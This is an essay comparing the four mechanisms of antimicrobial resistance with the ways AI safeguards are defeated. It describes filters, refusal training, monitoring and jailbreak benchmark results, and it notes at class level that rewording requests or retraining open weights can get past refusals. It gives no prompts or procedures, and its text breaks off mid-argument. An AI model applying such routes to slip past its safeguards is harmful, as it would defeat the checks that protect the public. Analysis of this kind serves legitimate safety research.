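# Do the four mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance describe how AI safeguards are defeated?

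## What AI safeguards do and what defeating one means

Microbiologists sort the ways microbes survive drugs into four mechanisms: destroying the drug, changing the part of the microbe the drug attacks, bypassing the process the drug blocks, and keeping the drug from building up inside the cell. People also get past the safeguards meant to stop AI models from giving harmful help. Do the publicly known ways of doing so fall into the same four categories, and which of the four have no counterpart?

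A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as help making a chemical weapon. Developers of the most capable models use several at once, and the terms they use vary more than the arrangement does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, includes measures against misuse in the model, in the service built around it, and in the security that protects the model's files from theft. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practices, has a similar division and adds the tests that developers run before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

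### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help with something dangerous. Services differ in which layers of safeguards they run, but a fully protected one has four.

An input filter checks the request first. A filter is a separate classifier, often a much smaller model than the one that writes the answer, that scores a text for how likely it is to be harmful. The input filter scores only the request, perhaps with the earlier conversation, because no answer exists yet. The developer picks a threshold, and the service blocks any request that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also turns away more of the students, doctors and researchers whose questions look similar.

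A request that scores below the threshold goes on to the model, where the safeguard is refusal training. Developers show the model harmful requests during training and reward it for declining them, until it usually does. The model can use the whole conversation and any instructions from the developer to decide whether to decline, help in part, or help fully. The same network interprets the request and produces the response, with no separate approval step, so a request it misreads can get an answer even if the training against that kind of request was thorough. A model that refuses usually still has the dangerous knowledge. Shah and colleagues would prefer to remove that knowledge, a technique called unlearning, but they say that this has so far proved elusive and may damage too many legitimate uses.

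An output filter then checks what the model has written and can withhold an answer or cut it off partway. Unlike the input filter, it has access to the answer, which can be harmful even when the request looks innocent. It still has to recognise the harm in whatever form the model has written it.

Monitoring comes last and works on a longer timescale. Shah and colleagues list three ways of detecting misuse: classifiers that score text, signals from the model's internal activity, and people who audit its outputs. Monitoring can draw on an account's whole history, so it can combine evidence from many exchanges that would not individually justify a block. The developer can then restrict or close the account, but cannot take back answers the user has already read. The same strategy includes access restrictions, which limit the riskier capabilities to vetted users.

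Outsiders can't easily tell how much each layer contributes. In late 2026, OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio early access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model, that differed only in their safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening, though earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along, presumably because the classifiers blocked requests that the model's training had not taught it to refuse. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed that the training was producing few refusals on that task.

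### Jailbreaks, and what the attacker holds

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. In a layered system, it must get past every layer that could block the answer. A prompt that gets the model to answer instead of refusing has defeated refusal training, but if the output filter then withholds the answer, the system as a whole has still worked. Monitoring differs from the other layers because it may catch a jailbreak that has already succeeded.

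Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, separate two things that casual discussion tends to mix. A hazard is the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the means by which someone gets the model to produce it. The same attack can serve many hazards, and many attacks can serve one hazard. The four mechanisms of resistance describe means, so the comparison with microbes concerns attacks. Whether the request was about weapons or about fraud makes no difference to which mechanism it resembles. (MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium behind the benchmark, has its own classification of attacks, built for jailbreaks from the start.)

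Attackers also differ in how much access they have. Most people can only send text. The same is true of the attacker in the MLCommons test, who controls the prompt and reads the reply but has no access to the model's internals or the developer's hidden instructions. This attacker can do even less than an ordinary customer, because the test allows only one message.

Someone who has a model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can run the model without using the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. An outsider would have to steal the weights of a closed model, which is why Shah and colleagues count security for the weights among the measures against misuse. Input filters, output filters and monitoring are part of the developer's service, so they are absent when a person runs the model on private hardware,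 unless that person installs them. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so every copy has them. But the holder can train the model further and change this safeguard directly, instead of searching for prompts that get past it. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, so the developer can't fix a weakness in copies already in circulation.

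Open-weight models can also be attacked with text alone, though. All eight systems in the MLCommons test have open weights, but the testers used only text prompts against them. The results therefore show how well those models resist prompts, not how long their safeguards would last against someone who tried to retrain them.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that produce an answer judged to break the rules. If 30 of 200 attacked requests produce such answers, the rate is 15%. Maple and colleagues conclude that rates from different benchmarks are difficult to interpret or compare, because the benchmarks differ in how they define harm, which prompts, attacks and models they use, and how they score the results.

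The scoring method alone can change an attack's measured success rate a good deal. HarmBench, a widely used test, uses a purpose-built classifier that returns yes or no. JailbreakBench uses a general language model to judge whether the answer is safe. A yes-or-no judge may count an answer as a success when it avoids refusing but contains almost nothing useful, so StrongREJECT also grades how specific and convincing the answer is. The judges in the MLCommons test tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

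A bare success rate also hides how the model behaves when nobody attacks it. To deal with this, MLCommons sends each request twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak. It then computes

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack.

The test used 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and reported on eleven attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. Well over half of the rate under attack was therefore present without any attack, and a reader who saw only the 18.65% would greatly overestimate the jailbreaks' effect. The increase also varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This decrease is hard to interpret because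 those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Judging errors could also account for some of it.

Two tests may measure different things even when the model's name is the same, so a rate measured at launch may not describe the service a month later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

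Some testers report costs instead of success rates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the cost of finding a way to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the July 2026 round, which covered four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. No formula converts such a cost into a success rate. The cost is arguably closer to what a defender wants to know, since a determined attacker cares less about how often a method fails than about how much it costs to find one that works.

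### How well safeguards hold in late 2026

The most current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests. Gray Swan also holds prize competitions in breaking AI models. The tracker's chemical and biological misuse tests cover 54 models each and include both single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. The published number is the "chance of a break within one attempt". For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, it is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, it is 2.3% and 3.3%. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

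These numbers are low, but they cover only one attempt, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, fifty attempts would produce at least one break about 77% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Fifty versions of a trick that does not work will mostly fail together, an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the independent calculation predicts, and monitoring may lead the provider to close the account before the fiftieth try. Neither 2.9% nor 77% is therefore a reliable estimate of the risk from a persistent attacker.

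Success in Gray Swan's competitions is uneven. One tally on the tracker shows 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, with each user message counted as an attempt. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got a break at all. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, and if success were only luck, almost anyone who sent that many would have had at least one break. Some participants surely sent far fewer, but skill and persistence must explain much of the remaining difference. In the competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. These rates are not directly comparable with the weapons figures, because they come from people competing for prizes on different tasks, and an attempt in the weapons tests may include more than one message.

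Developers do not treat the problem as solved either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei also discloses that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters in the sense used here. The company found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Press coverage has sometimes confused this pause with another decision in the essay, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026),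 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay is meant to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Only the release pause bears on jailbreaks. Amodei ties the standard for a filter to the capability of the model behind it, so a filter that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, even if the filter works as well as before.

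### The limit on detail

This report describes jailbreaks only by class and gives no prompts, templates, procedures or combinations of techniques. If no publicly known jailbreak fits one of the four mechanisms, the report leaves that mechanism without a match, because supplying one would mean inventing an attack.

MLCommons keeps a similar limit. It publishes its methods, broad categories of attack and pooled results, but withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and procedures for transforming a request. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues give two main reasons for withholding it. Working details make misuse easier, especially when an attack works on more than one model or the model has open weights. Publishing them also makes the test less reliable, because a developer can train a model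 against the published prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons treated each decision to disclose as irreversible and weighed it against the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one.

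## The four ways microbes resist antimicrobials

An antimicrobial is a drug that kills microbes or stops their growth. An antibiotic is an antimicrobial that acts on bacteria, and nearly all the standard examples of resistance come from bacteria. Most antibiotics bind to and disable one particular part of the bacterium, called the target. Each of the four resistance mechanisms removes a condition the drug needs to harm the cell. With reduced accumulation, too little of the drug reaches the target. With inactivation, the drug does not reach the target in its active form. With target alteration, the drug no longer fits the target well enough to bind. With bypass, the cell no longer needs what the target was doing.

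Resistance is a matter of degree, which microbiologists measure by the minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest concentration of a drug that stops a microbe from growing. *CARD 2023* (Alcock, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) describes the Comprehensive Antibiotic Resistance Database (CARD), a catalogue of resistance genes run from McMaster University. Its curators normally accept a gene only if a published experiment shows that it raises this concentration. A small rise may mean only that the patient needs a larger dose. If the concentration rises above what a patient can safely take, the drug no longer works as a treatment, even though a high enough concentration would still stop the microbe in the laboratory.

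### Inactivation

Most bacteria build a wall outside the cell membrane, a mesh of sugar chains linked by short peptides. Penicillin targets the enzymes, called penicillin-binding proteins, that make these links. Penicillin resembles the end of the peptide these enzymes normally work on, so an enzyme can react with the drug instead. The reaction opens penicillin's four-atom β-lactam ring and leaves the drug stuck to the enzyme. Without working enzymes, the bacterium cannot maintain its wall, and it bursts.

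Many resistant bacteria make a β-lactamase, an enzyme that opens the same ring before the drug reaches the penicillin-binding proteins that build the cell wall. Unlike those proteins, a β-lactamase releases the opened molecule and can then open another, so a small amount of enzyme can destroy a lot of penicillin. The opened molecule can no longer bind to the penicillin-binding proteins. The proteins themselves have not changed, and intact penicillin would still disable them, so a related drug that the β-lactamase cannot open may still kill the bacterium.

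Enzymes can inactivate a drug without breaking it apart. *Overview of Antibiotic Resistance Mechanisms*, from PDB-101, the teaching website of the Protein Data Bank (an archive of molecular structures), distinguishes enzymes that break bonds in a drug from enzymes that add chemical groups to it. Bacteria resist the aminoglycosides, a family that includes streptomycin and gentamicin, with enzymes that attach one of three kinds of chemical group to the molecule. The added group changes the drug's shape or charge, which keeps it from binding to the ribosome, the structure that makes the cell's proteins.

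An inactivating enzyme works only on drugs it can bind. *Bacterial Resistance to Antimicrobial Agents* (Varela, Stephen and colleagues, 2021) traces how the β-lactamases changed as new drugs came into use. The early ones broke down penicillin. Variants that could break down methicillin and ampicillin appeared after doctors began to prescribe those drugs, and a few mutations in existing enzymes produced variants that break down a wide range of cephalosporins, a related family of drugs. These extended-spectrum enzymes bind the older drugs less well than the enzymes they evolved from. NDM, an enzyme that emerged in 2009, confers resistance to every β-lactam drug except aztreonam.

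β-lactamases make up about 71% of the resistance determinants in CARD, but that figure does not mean that inactivation accounts for 71% of resistance. Researchers have named and catalogued this family with unusual thoroughness, and Alcock and colleagues report that the curators accept β-lactamases from a United States government catalogue even without the usual experimental evidence. A different count gives a different picture. Among genomes that users had voluntarily submitted to the database's analysis service, about 60% contained a gene from one large family of drug pumps. Neither figure comes from a representative sample of infections.

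Inactivation was the first of the four mechanisms to be clearly described. Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, two of the Oxford scientists who developed penicillin as a medicine, reported in *Nature* that a bacterial enzyme destroyed it. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, dates their paper to December 28, 1940. An online bibliography of medical history, in its entry on Abraham, dates the first report of penicillin's effect on human infections, which covered ten cases, to 1941. Varela and colleagues say the first β-lactamase was discovered soon after penicillin entered clinical use, but by these dates the enzyme paper was published before the report on human infections. Resistance genes existed long before penicillin was used as a medicine. PDB-101 cites a study that found genes for resistance to β-lactams and two other drug families in 30,000-year-old permafrost.

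### Target alteration

Erythromycin, a macrolide antibiotic, stops bacteria from making proteins by binding to the larger of the ribosome's two parts. Some resistant bacteria carry an Erm enzyme, which attaches methyl groups to a particular point on the ribosome's RNA, where they take up room the drug needs to bind. The erythromycin is intact and present in the usual amount, but it binds too poorly to stop the ribosome from making proteins.

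Enzymes that modify the ribosome work much like those that disable aminoglycosides. Both add a small group, and the drug no longer fits its binding site. The mechanism is classed as inactivation if the enzyme modifies the drug and as target alteration if it modifies the ribosome. The difference matters because a bacterium with a modified ribosome may resist every drug that binds at that site, including drugs that no enzyme can inactivate. Erm enzymes, for example, confer resistance to both macrolides and lincosamides, though the two families differ chemically.

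A mutation in the gene for the target can have the same effect without an extra enzyme. Fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin act on gyrase, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA to relieve the twisting that builds up when the cell copies it. The drug binds while the DNA is cut and stops gyrase from rejoining it. The drug binds less tightly to a mutated gyrase, which can still cut and rejoin DNA. CARD's *antibiotic resistant gene variant or mutant* entry classifies mutated ribosomal RNA and mutated DNA topoisomerases, the enzyme family that includes gyrase, under target alteration.

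Varela and colleagues point out that a bacterium usually cannot become resistant by losing the protein a drug attacks, because drug developers choose targets that the cell needs. The target has to change so that the drug binds less tightly but the protein still works well enough for the cell to grow. Some mutations that would prevent binding also stop the protein from working, and a cell with one of those does not survive to pass it on.

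The target need not be a protein. Vancomycin binds to the end of a peptide used to build the cell wall. This peptide normally ends in two units of the amino acid D-alanine, but in resistant enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, it ends in D-alanine followed by D-lactate. The bacteria can still build a sound wall, but vancomycin binds much less well to the new ending. This resistance requires a cluster of genes, because the cell has to produce the new ending and stop using the old one.

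### Bypass

Bacteria need folate, a B vitamin, to make the building blocks of DNA. People get folate from food, but most bacteria have to make their own. Two kinds of antibiotic interrupt this process at different steps. Sulfonamides resemble pABA, one of the ingredients of folate, and occupy the enzyme that normally uses it. Trimethoprim blocks a later enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase, which converts folate into the form the cell can use.

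Bacteria that resist these drugs often carry an additional gene for a second version of the blocked enzyme. PDB-101 describes the Sul enzymes, which bind pABA more readily than the sulfonamide sulfamethoxazole. The Dfr enzymes are substitutes for the enzyme in the later step, and they work despite trimethoprim. The original enzyme is often still present and still blocked, but the substitute allows the cell to keep producing folate.

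In bypass, the drug enters the cell in its active form and disables its target, but the cell no longer depends on that target. Bypass can be distinguished from target alteration by whether the original target is still present, unchanged and open to attack. It is when the bacterium uses a substitute enzyme, but not when its gyrase or ribosome has been altered.

PDB-101 reports that some Group A *Streptococcus*, the bacterium behind many throat infections, has a gene that lets it take up ready-made folate compounds from the person it infects. Sulfamethoxazole can then block the bacterium's own production without starving it of folate. This is a more complete bypass than the Sul and Dfr enzymes provide, because each of those replaces only one step in making folate, while the streptococcus can get folate without making it. This resistance works only where the host supplies folate.

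### Reduced accumulation

A bacterium can also survive if too little of the drug stays inside it, even when the drug's target, the bacterium's metabolism and the drug molecule are all unchanged. It can let less of the drug in, pump more out, or both.

Limiting drug entry matters most in Gram-negative bacteria, which have a second membrane outside the cell wall. Many water-soluble drugs, including β-lactams, cross this outer membrane through porins, proteins that form water-filled channels. If the cell makes fewer or narrower porins, less of the drug gets through. *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, becomes less susceptible to β-lactams when it switches to a porin with a smaller channel. Porins also admit nutrients, so a cell that closed them all would grow more slowly.

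Efflux is the active pumping of a drug out of the cell. A classic example is the efflux of tetracycline, which stops protein production by binding to the smaller part of the ribosome. The review *Tetracyclines, a timely resurgence or doomed to fail again?* describes pumps in the cell's inner membrane that let a proton in and use the energy to push out a tetracycline molecule bound to a metal ion. Some pumps export only tetracyclines, while others export many unrelated drugs. One of the latter, AcrAB-TolC in *Escherichia coli*, is an assembly of three proteins that spans both membranes and discharges drugs outside the cell. A single pump of this kind can make a bacterium less susceptible to several families of antibiotic at once, whereas a β-lactamase acts on only one family.

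A simplified model makes the effect easier to follow. Suppose the drug can diffuse through the membrane in either direction, with an entry rate P, so that

net entry = P × (outside concentration − inside concentration).

Suppose also that a pump removes the drug at a rate proportional to how much is inside, or k × inside concentration. The level inside stops changing when the drug comes in as fast as the pump removes it. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

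inside concentration = outside concentration × P / (P + k).

Without a pump, k is 0 and the drug reaches the same concentration inside the cell as outside. With P = 1 and k = 9, the concentration inside is one tenth of that outside, so it takes ten times the dose to get the same amount of drug to the ribosomes. If 2 milligrams per litre stops an ordinary cell, stopping the cell with the pump takes 20. The drug will not cure a patient who can safely take only enough to reach 10 milligrams per litre, even though it binds equally well to the ribosomes of both cells.

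The formula also shows that slower entry does little by itself. If k is 0, the inside concentration eventually reaches the outside concentration whatever the value of P, and a narrower porin only delays it. Slow entry matters when something is also removing active drug, which can be a β-lactamase as well as a pump, so k can represent the enzyme's activity. With a weak β-lactamase (k = 1) and P = 1, the concentration of active drug inside is half the outside concentration. If narrower porins then cut P to 0.1, it falls to one eleventh of the outside concentration. Inactivation and reduced accumulation are separate mechanisms, but together they can produce far more resistance than either would alone.

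The formula simplifies what happens in real cells. A pump has a maximum speed, so a high enough concentration can overwhelm it, and the dose may then need to rise by less than the formula predicts. Growing cells also dilute whatever is inside them. The tenfold figure is an illustration and wasn't measured in any particular bacterium.

A cell may contain little of a drug because the drug enters slowly or because the cell removes it quickly, and until 1980 it was not clear that bacteria could pump tetracycline out. Laura McMurry, Richard Petrucci and Stuart Levy usually get the credit for showing that they do, but according to UCLouvain's page *Antibiotic transporters*, Ball, Shales and Chopra reported increased efflux of tetracycline in resistant *E. coli* in March 1980. McMurry, Petrucci and Levy followed in July with evidence that four genetically different resistance determinants all caused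 active efflux, which showed that efflux was a common component of tetracycline resistance.

Microbes have other defences against tetracycline besides pumps. Roberts's *Tetracycline resistance determinants* reports 60 distinct genes for resistance to the drug. Of these, 33 code for efflux pumps, 13 code for enzymes that inactivate the drug, and one works in an unknown way. The other 13 protect the ribosome by a mechanism that does not fit neatly into any of the four classes.

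### Target protection and other ways of counting

TetM is the best-known of these protective proteins. It attaches to the ribosome, dislodges the tetracycline bound there, and changes the ribosome's shape so that the drug doesn't immediately bind again. The drug remains intact and inside the cell, the ribosome has no mutation or permanent chemical change, and the cell has no other way of making proteins. Target alteration is the closest of the four classes, since the ribosome's shape changes temporarily, but the bacterium survives mainly because a separate protein keeps removing the drug. Alcock and colleagues mention a similar protein, HelR, which ejects rifamycin from the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

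Authors classify such cases differently and disagree on how many classes there are. *Design and Synthesis of Novel Antimicrobial Agents* lists three: inactivation of the drug, a lower concentration inside the cell, and altered targets. *An overview of the antimicrobial resistance mechanisms of bacteria* and *Antimicrobial Resistance in Oral Healthcare* both list four: limited uptake, a modified target, inactivation, and efflux. These two reviews count efflux and limited uptake separately and have no class for bypass, so their four classes may differ from another author's four.

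PDB-101 also lists four mechanisms. It groups porins and pumps under decreased permeability, and its last category, "global cellular adaptations", covers complex changes to the cell that fit nowhere else. The site's longer overview lists pumps separately, which makes five. Varela and colleagues list six, including target protection and the formation of biofilms, which are dense communities of bacteria on a surface.

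CARD's scheme is finer than these because its curators have to label every gene consistently, so small differences in mechanism matter more than in a review or textbook, which needs a short list that students can remember. By 2022 the database had eight resistance mechanisms, one of them added since 2020. They separate efflux from reduced permeability and divide target modification into alteration, replacement and protection. The catalogue has since grown from 6,627 terms in 2022 to 8,582 in CARD's *The Comprehensive Antibiotic Resistance Database*, but most of that growth need not affect the list of mechanisms. The project notes in CARD's *ARO* describe work on the scheme as "housekeeping", mainly adding new genes, though the curators are still refining how they describe efflux.

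The table compares where some of the cases go. "Substitution" and "protection" are subdivisions that PDB-101 uses within its class of modified targets.

| Case | Four classes used here | PDB-101 | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-lactamase opens penicillin | inactivation | modified drug | inactivation |
| Mutated target of rifamycin | target alteration | modified target | target alteration |
| New wall ending that vancomycin binds poorly | target alteration | modified target (substitution) | target alteration |
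| Substitute enzyme that trimethoprim does not block | bypass | modified target (substitution) | target replacement |
| TetM dislodges tetracycline | no clear place | modified target (protection) | target protection |
| Narrower porin | reduced accumulation | reduced permeability | reduced permeability |
| Tetracycline pump | reduced accumulation | efflux | efflux |

Inactivation is the most stable class, and everyone agrees that β-lactamases belong in it. But Varela and colleagues also list them under target protection, because the enzymes protect the cell wall. They do have that effect, but by that reasoning nearly every resistance mechanism would count as protection. A classification of mechanisms is useful only if it sorts them by how they work, since they all have the same result.

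The boundary between target alteration and bypass is less clear. PDB-101 puts vancomycin's changed binding site and the substitute folate enzymes in the same subdivision. CARD's terms separate them. In a gene table on the bioinformatics site BioSino, a gene from one of the vancomycin clusters is listed under target alteration and a gene for a trimethoprim-resistant enzyme under target replacement. CARD's division follows the causal difference more closely, because in the vancomycin case the cell largely stops making the material that the drug binds, while in the trimethoprim case it adds an enzyme and can keep the old one.

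### How to classify MRSA

Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) is the best-known case on this boundary. Methicillin is a β-lactam and attacks the same wall-building enzymes as penicillin. MRSA has usually acquired a gene from other bacteria, *mecA*, which codes for an extra penicillin-binding protein called PBP2a. β-lactams bind poorly to PBP2a. According to CARD, β-lactams disrupt wall building in a susceptible strain by binding to its native proteins, but in MRSA, PBP2a can continue building the wall.

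CARD's *mecA* entry classifies this as target replacement, while Varela and colleagues describe PBP2a as an altered penicillin-binding protein, which makes MRSA a case of target alteration. Both describe the same process in the cell. Varela and colleagues compare the new protein with the one whose function it takes over, and find that the drug binds the new one poorly. CARD's label emphasizes where the new protein came from and what it replaces.

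MRSA belongs under bypass by the same test that separates a substitute folate enzyme from a mutated gyrase. Its native penicillin-binding proteins are still present, and methicillin can still disable them, but another enzyme, PBP2a, links the cell wall. It would be inconsistent to call the Dfr enzymes a bypass and PBP2a an alteration, since both are extra enzymes that perform a blocked step. One could reasonably reserve "bypass" for a different route, such as taking folate from the host, and put both under target replacement. That would require either a fifth class or a definition of target alteration that includes unchanged targets.

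### Survival outside the four classes

Some bacteria survive an antibiotic because they never had its target. *Mycoplasma*, for example, has no peptidoglycan wall, so penicillin has nothing to act on. The four classes don't naturally cover such bacteria, because they describe how a susceptible kind of microbe comes to withstand a drug.

Changes to the cell surface are harder to classify. Daptomycin, an antibiotic that carries a positive charge when bound to calcium, kills bacteria by making pores in their membrane. PDB-101 reports that resistant enterococci give their membrane a more positive charge, which repels the drug. This could count as target alteration, because the membrane is the target. It also resembles reduced accumulation, because it keeps the drug away, although daptomycin doesn't need to enter the cell to work. PDB-101 uses neither label and calls the change a global adaptation.

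Bacteria can also survive a drug through tolerance. A tolerant bacterium stops growing at the same drug concentration as an ordinary one, so its minimum inhibitory concentration has not risen, but it takes longer to die. Penicillin, for instance, kills bacteria mainly when they are building new wall, so one that grows very slowly can outlast a course of treatment that would have killed a faster-growing one. Its target may be normal and the drug may be intact and at full strength, but the drug does less damage while the process it disrupts is slow or stopped. Tolerance also differs from bypass, because the cell has no other way to build its wall and is only building it more slowly or later. Biofilms often contain such slow-growing cells, which is one reason infections on implants and catheters are hard to cure.

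Persistence is tolerance in a small part of a population. Most of the bacteria die quickly, but a few dormant cells, called persisters, survive. *Mechanistic insights into nanoparticle surface-bacterial membrane interactions in overcoming antibiotic resistance* puts them at around 1% of the bacteria in a culture, though the share varies widely with species and conditions. When treatment ends, the persisters can grow again and bring the infection back. Their descendants are mostly as susceptible as the original population, so the same drug will again kill all but a few of them. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the infection's return alone whether the bacteria have become resistant.

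## The case that the four mechanisms carry over

The best argument for using the four mechanisms outside biology is that each of them removes one condition that a drug needs in order to work:

drug works = enough arrives AND it is active AND it binds AND the cell needs the target.

These conditions do not depend on chemistry, so the same reasoning should apply to anything that has to reach a target, recognise it and stop it.

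To stop an attack, a filter must be run on the relevant text, work as its developers built it, and recognise the text as harmful by a feature the attack needs. The repair depends on which of these fails. Retraining helps a filter that doesn't recognise an attack, but not one that the service never runs on the relevant text. A developer who knows only that a jailbreak succeeded doesn't know what to fix. Classifying attacks by point of failure would therefore be useful even if microbes and requests had nothing else in common.

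This generality is also a weakness, because examples of each mechanism are too easy to find to count as evidence that the mechanisms carry over. Suppose a night watchman turns away anyone without a pass. A burglar can knock the watchman out, forge a pass, climb in through a window, or choose a night when the watchman has to cover ten doors. All four mechanisms seem to be there, but studying antimicrobial resistance would teach us little about burglary.

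Nor is the list of conditions complete, even for bacteria. Tolerant bacteria, and those that TetM protects, can survive when all four hold.

### Earlier comparisons

No published work appears to apply the four mechanisms to jailbreaks, so nobody else has tested the assignments made here. The closest comparison between antibiotic resistance and AI concerns policy. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, asks how closely early efforts to prevent resistance resemble present efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it would make their microbes resistant. Stewart compares how early such warnings came, how many scientists shared them and how quickly anyone could learn whether a policy worked. The comparison covers neither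 how bacteria resist the drug nor jailbreaks.

Researchers who protect AI systems have borrowed from biology, mostly from the immune system. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) matches tiers of immunity to layers of defence for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector with a memory bank that it updates as new attacks arrive. *Challenges in cybersecurity*, by Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, describes an immune-inspired system that, as early as 1996, learned a computer's normal behaviour and responded to unfamiliar patterns without needing a database of known attacks. All of this work draws on how the body defends itself, whereas the four mechanisms describe how microbes survive.

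Biological accounts of email spam come closer. In 2006 Pu and Webb compared changes in spam to evolution, as Guerra, Guedes and colleagues recount in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They used "extinction" for cases where spammers abandoned a technique and "co-existence" for cases where spammers kept using one that filters could detect. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages using the tests built into SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. Each test looks for a particular feature of spam. About 51% of the tests showed extinction and 31% co-existence, compared with 48% and 13% in the original study. The figures are hard to compare because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria and the filter had changed between the studies. The labels also describe only whether a technique lasted, whereas the four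 mechanisms describe how it got past the filter.

### Two ways to assign the roles

Schrom and colleagues warn that comparisons between computer attacks and diseases need care because attackers have different goals. They liken spyware, which needs the computer to keep running, to a herpesvirus that stays dormant for long periods rather than to Ebola, which quickly destroys its host. A comparison with drug resistance needs the same care, starting with what corresponds to the microbe, a question with two reasonable answers.

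| Role | In an infection | Request as microbe | Model as microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | an antibiotic | a filter, or the model's trained refusal | safety training |
| Microbe | a bacterium | a harmful request | the model |
| Target | the part the drug binds | the features that mark the request as harmful | the parameters behind the model's willingness to give harmful help |
| Killing | the cell dies or stops growing | the request gets no harmful answer | the model stops giving harmful help but keeps running |
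| Inheritance | cells pass on their genes | people reuse and adapt wording that worked | copies and retrained versions start from the same parameters |

How an attack is classified depends on whether the request or the model is treated as the microbe. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it until it no longer refuses. If the request is the microbe, the microbe is unchanged and the drug, which is the trained refusal, is gone. The nearest class is inactivation, although a bacterium makes its own β-lactamase and the request did nothing to the model. If the model is the microbe, the microbe itself has changed, so target alteration is nearer. Now suppose someone rewords a request until the model answers it. This looks like target alteration if the request is the microbe, but if the model is the microbe there is nothing to classify, because the model hasn't changed.

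The two readings also differ on what counts as a drug. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that filtering does not change how the model behaves. A filter can therefore count as a drug if the microbe is the request, but not if the microbe is the model.

The microbe in the analogy can stand for either the request or the model. Each comparison has to keep to one reading throughout, because someone who switched between them could find a match for almost any jailbreak. Treating the request as the microbe suits most cases, since a jailbreak is by definition an input, but the model is the more natural choice for attacks that change the weights.

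### Three tests for a match

The analogy can hold even though microbes and requests look nothing alike. Gentner (1983) argues in *Structure-Mapping*, an influential psychological theory of analogy, that an analogy carries over relations between things but leaves out most of their individual attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to do work, and their shapes don't matter.

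Some relations matter more than others in an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but when an atom is compared to the solar system, only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and its electrons. This is because mass, force and distance are part of a connected set of relations that explains why one body circles another. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations, often causal ones, systematicity.

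*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a later encyclopedia entry, adds that each element on one side of an analogy should correspond to exactly one on the other, and that people use the shared structure to draw new inferences. These inferences may be wrong, so people have to check them against the facts and, if they have a practical goal, for relevance to that goal. The theory describes how people understand analogies, so it can't show that any particular analogy is sound, but it does suggest three tests.

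For the comparison to hold, something in the AI case must correspond to each of the drug, the microbe, the target, the killing and the inheritance, and these correspondences must stay the same throughout. The comparison fails if, for example, the filter is the drug in one sentence and the target in the next.

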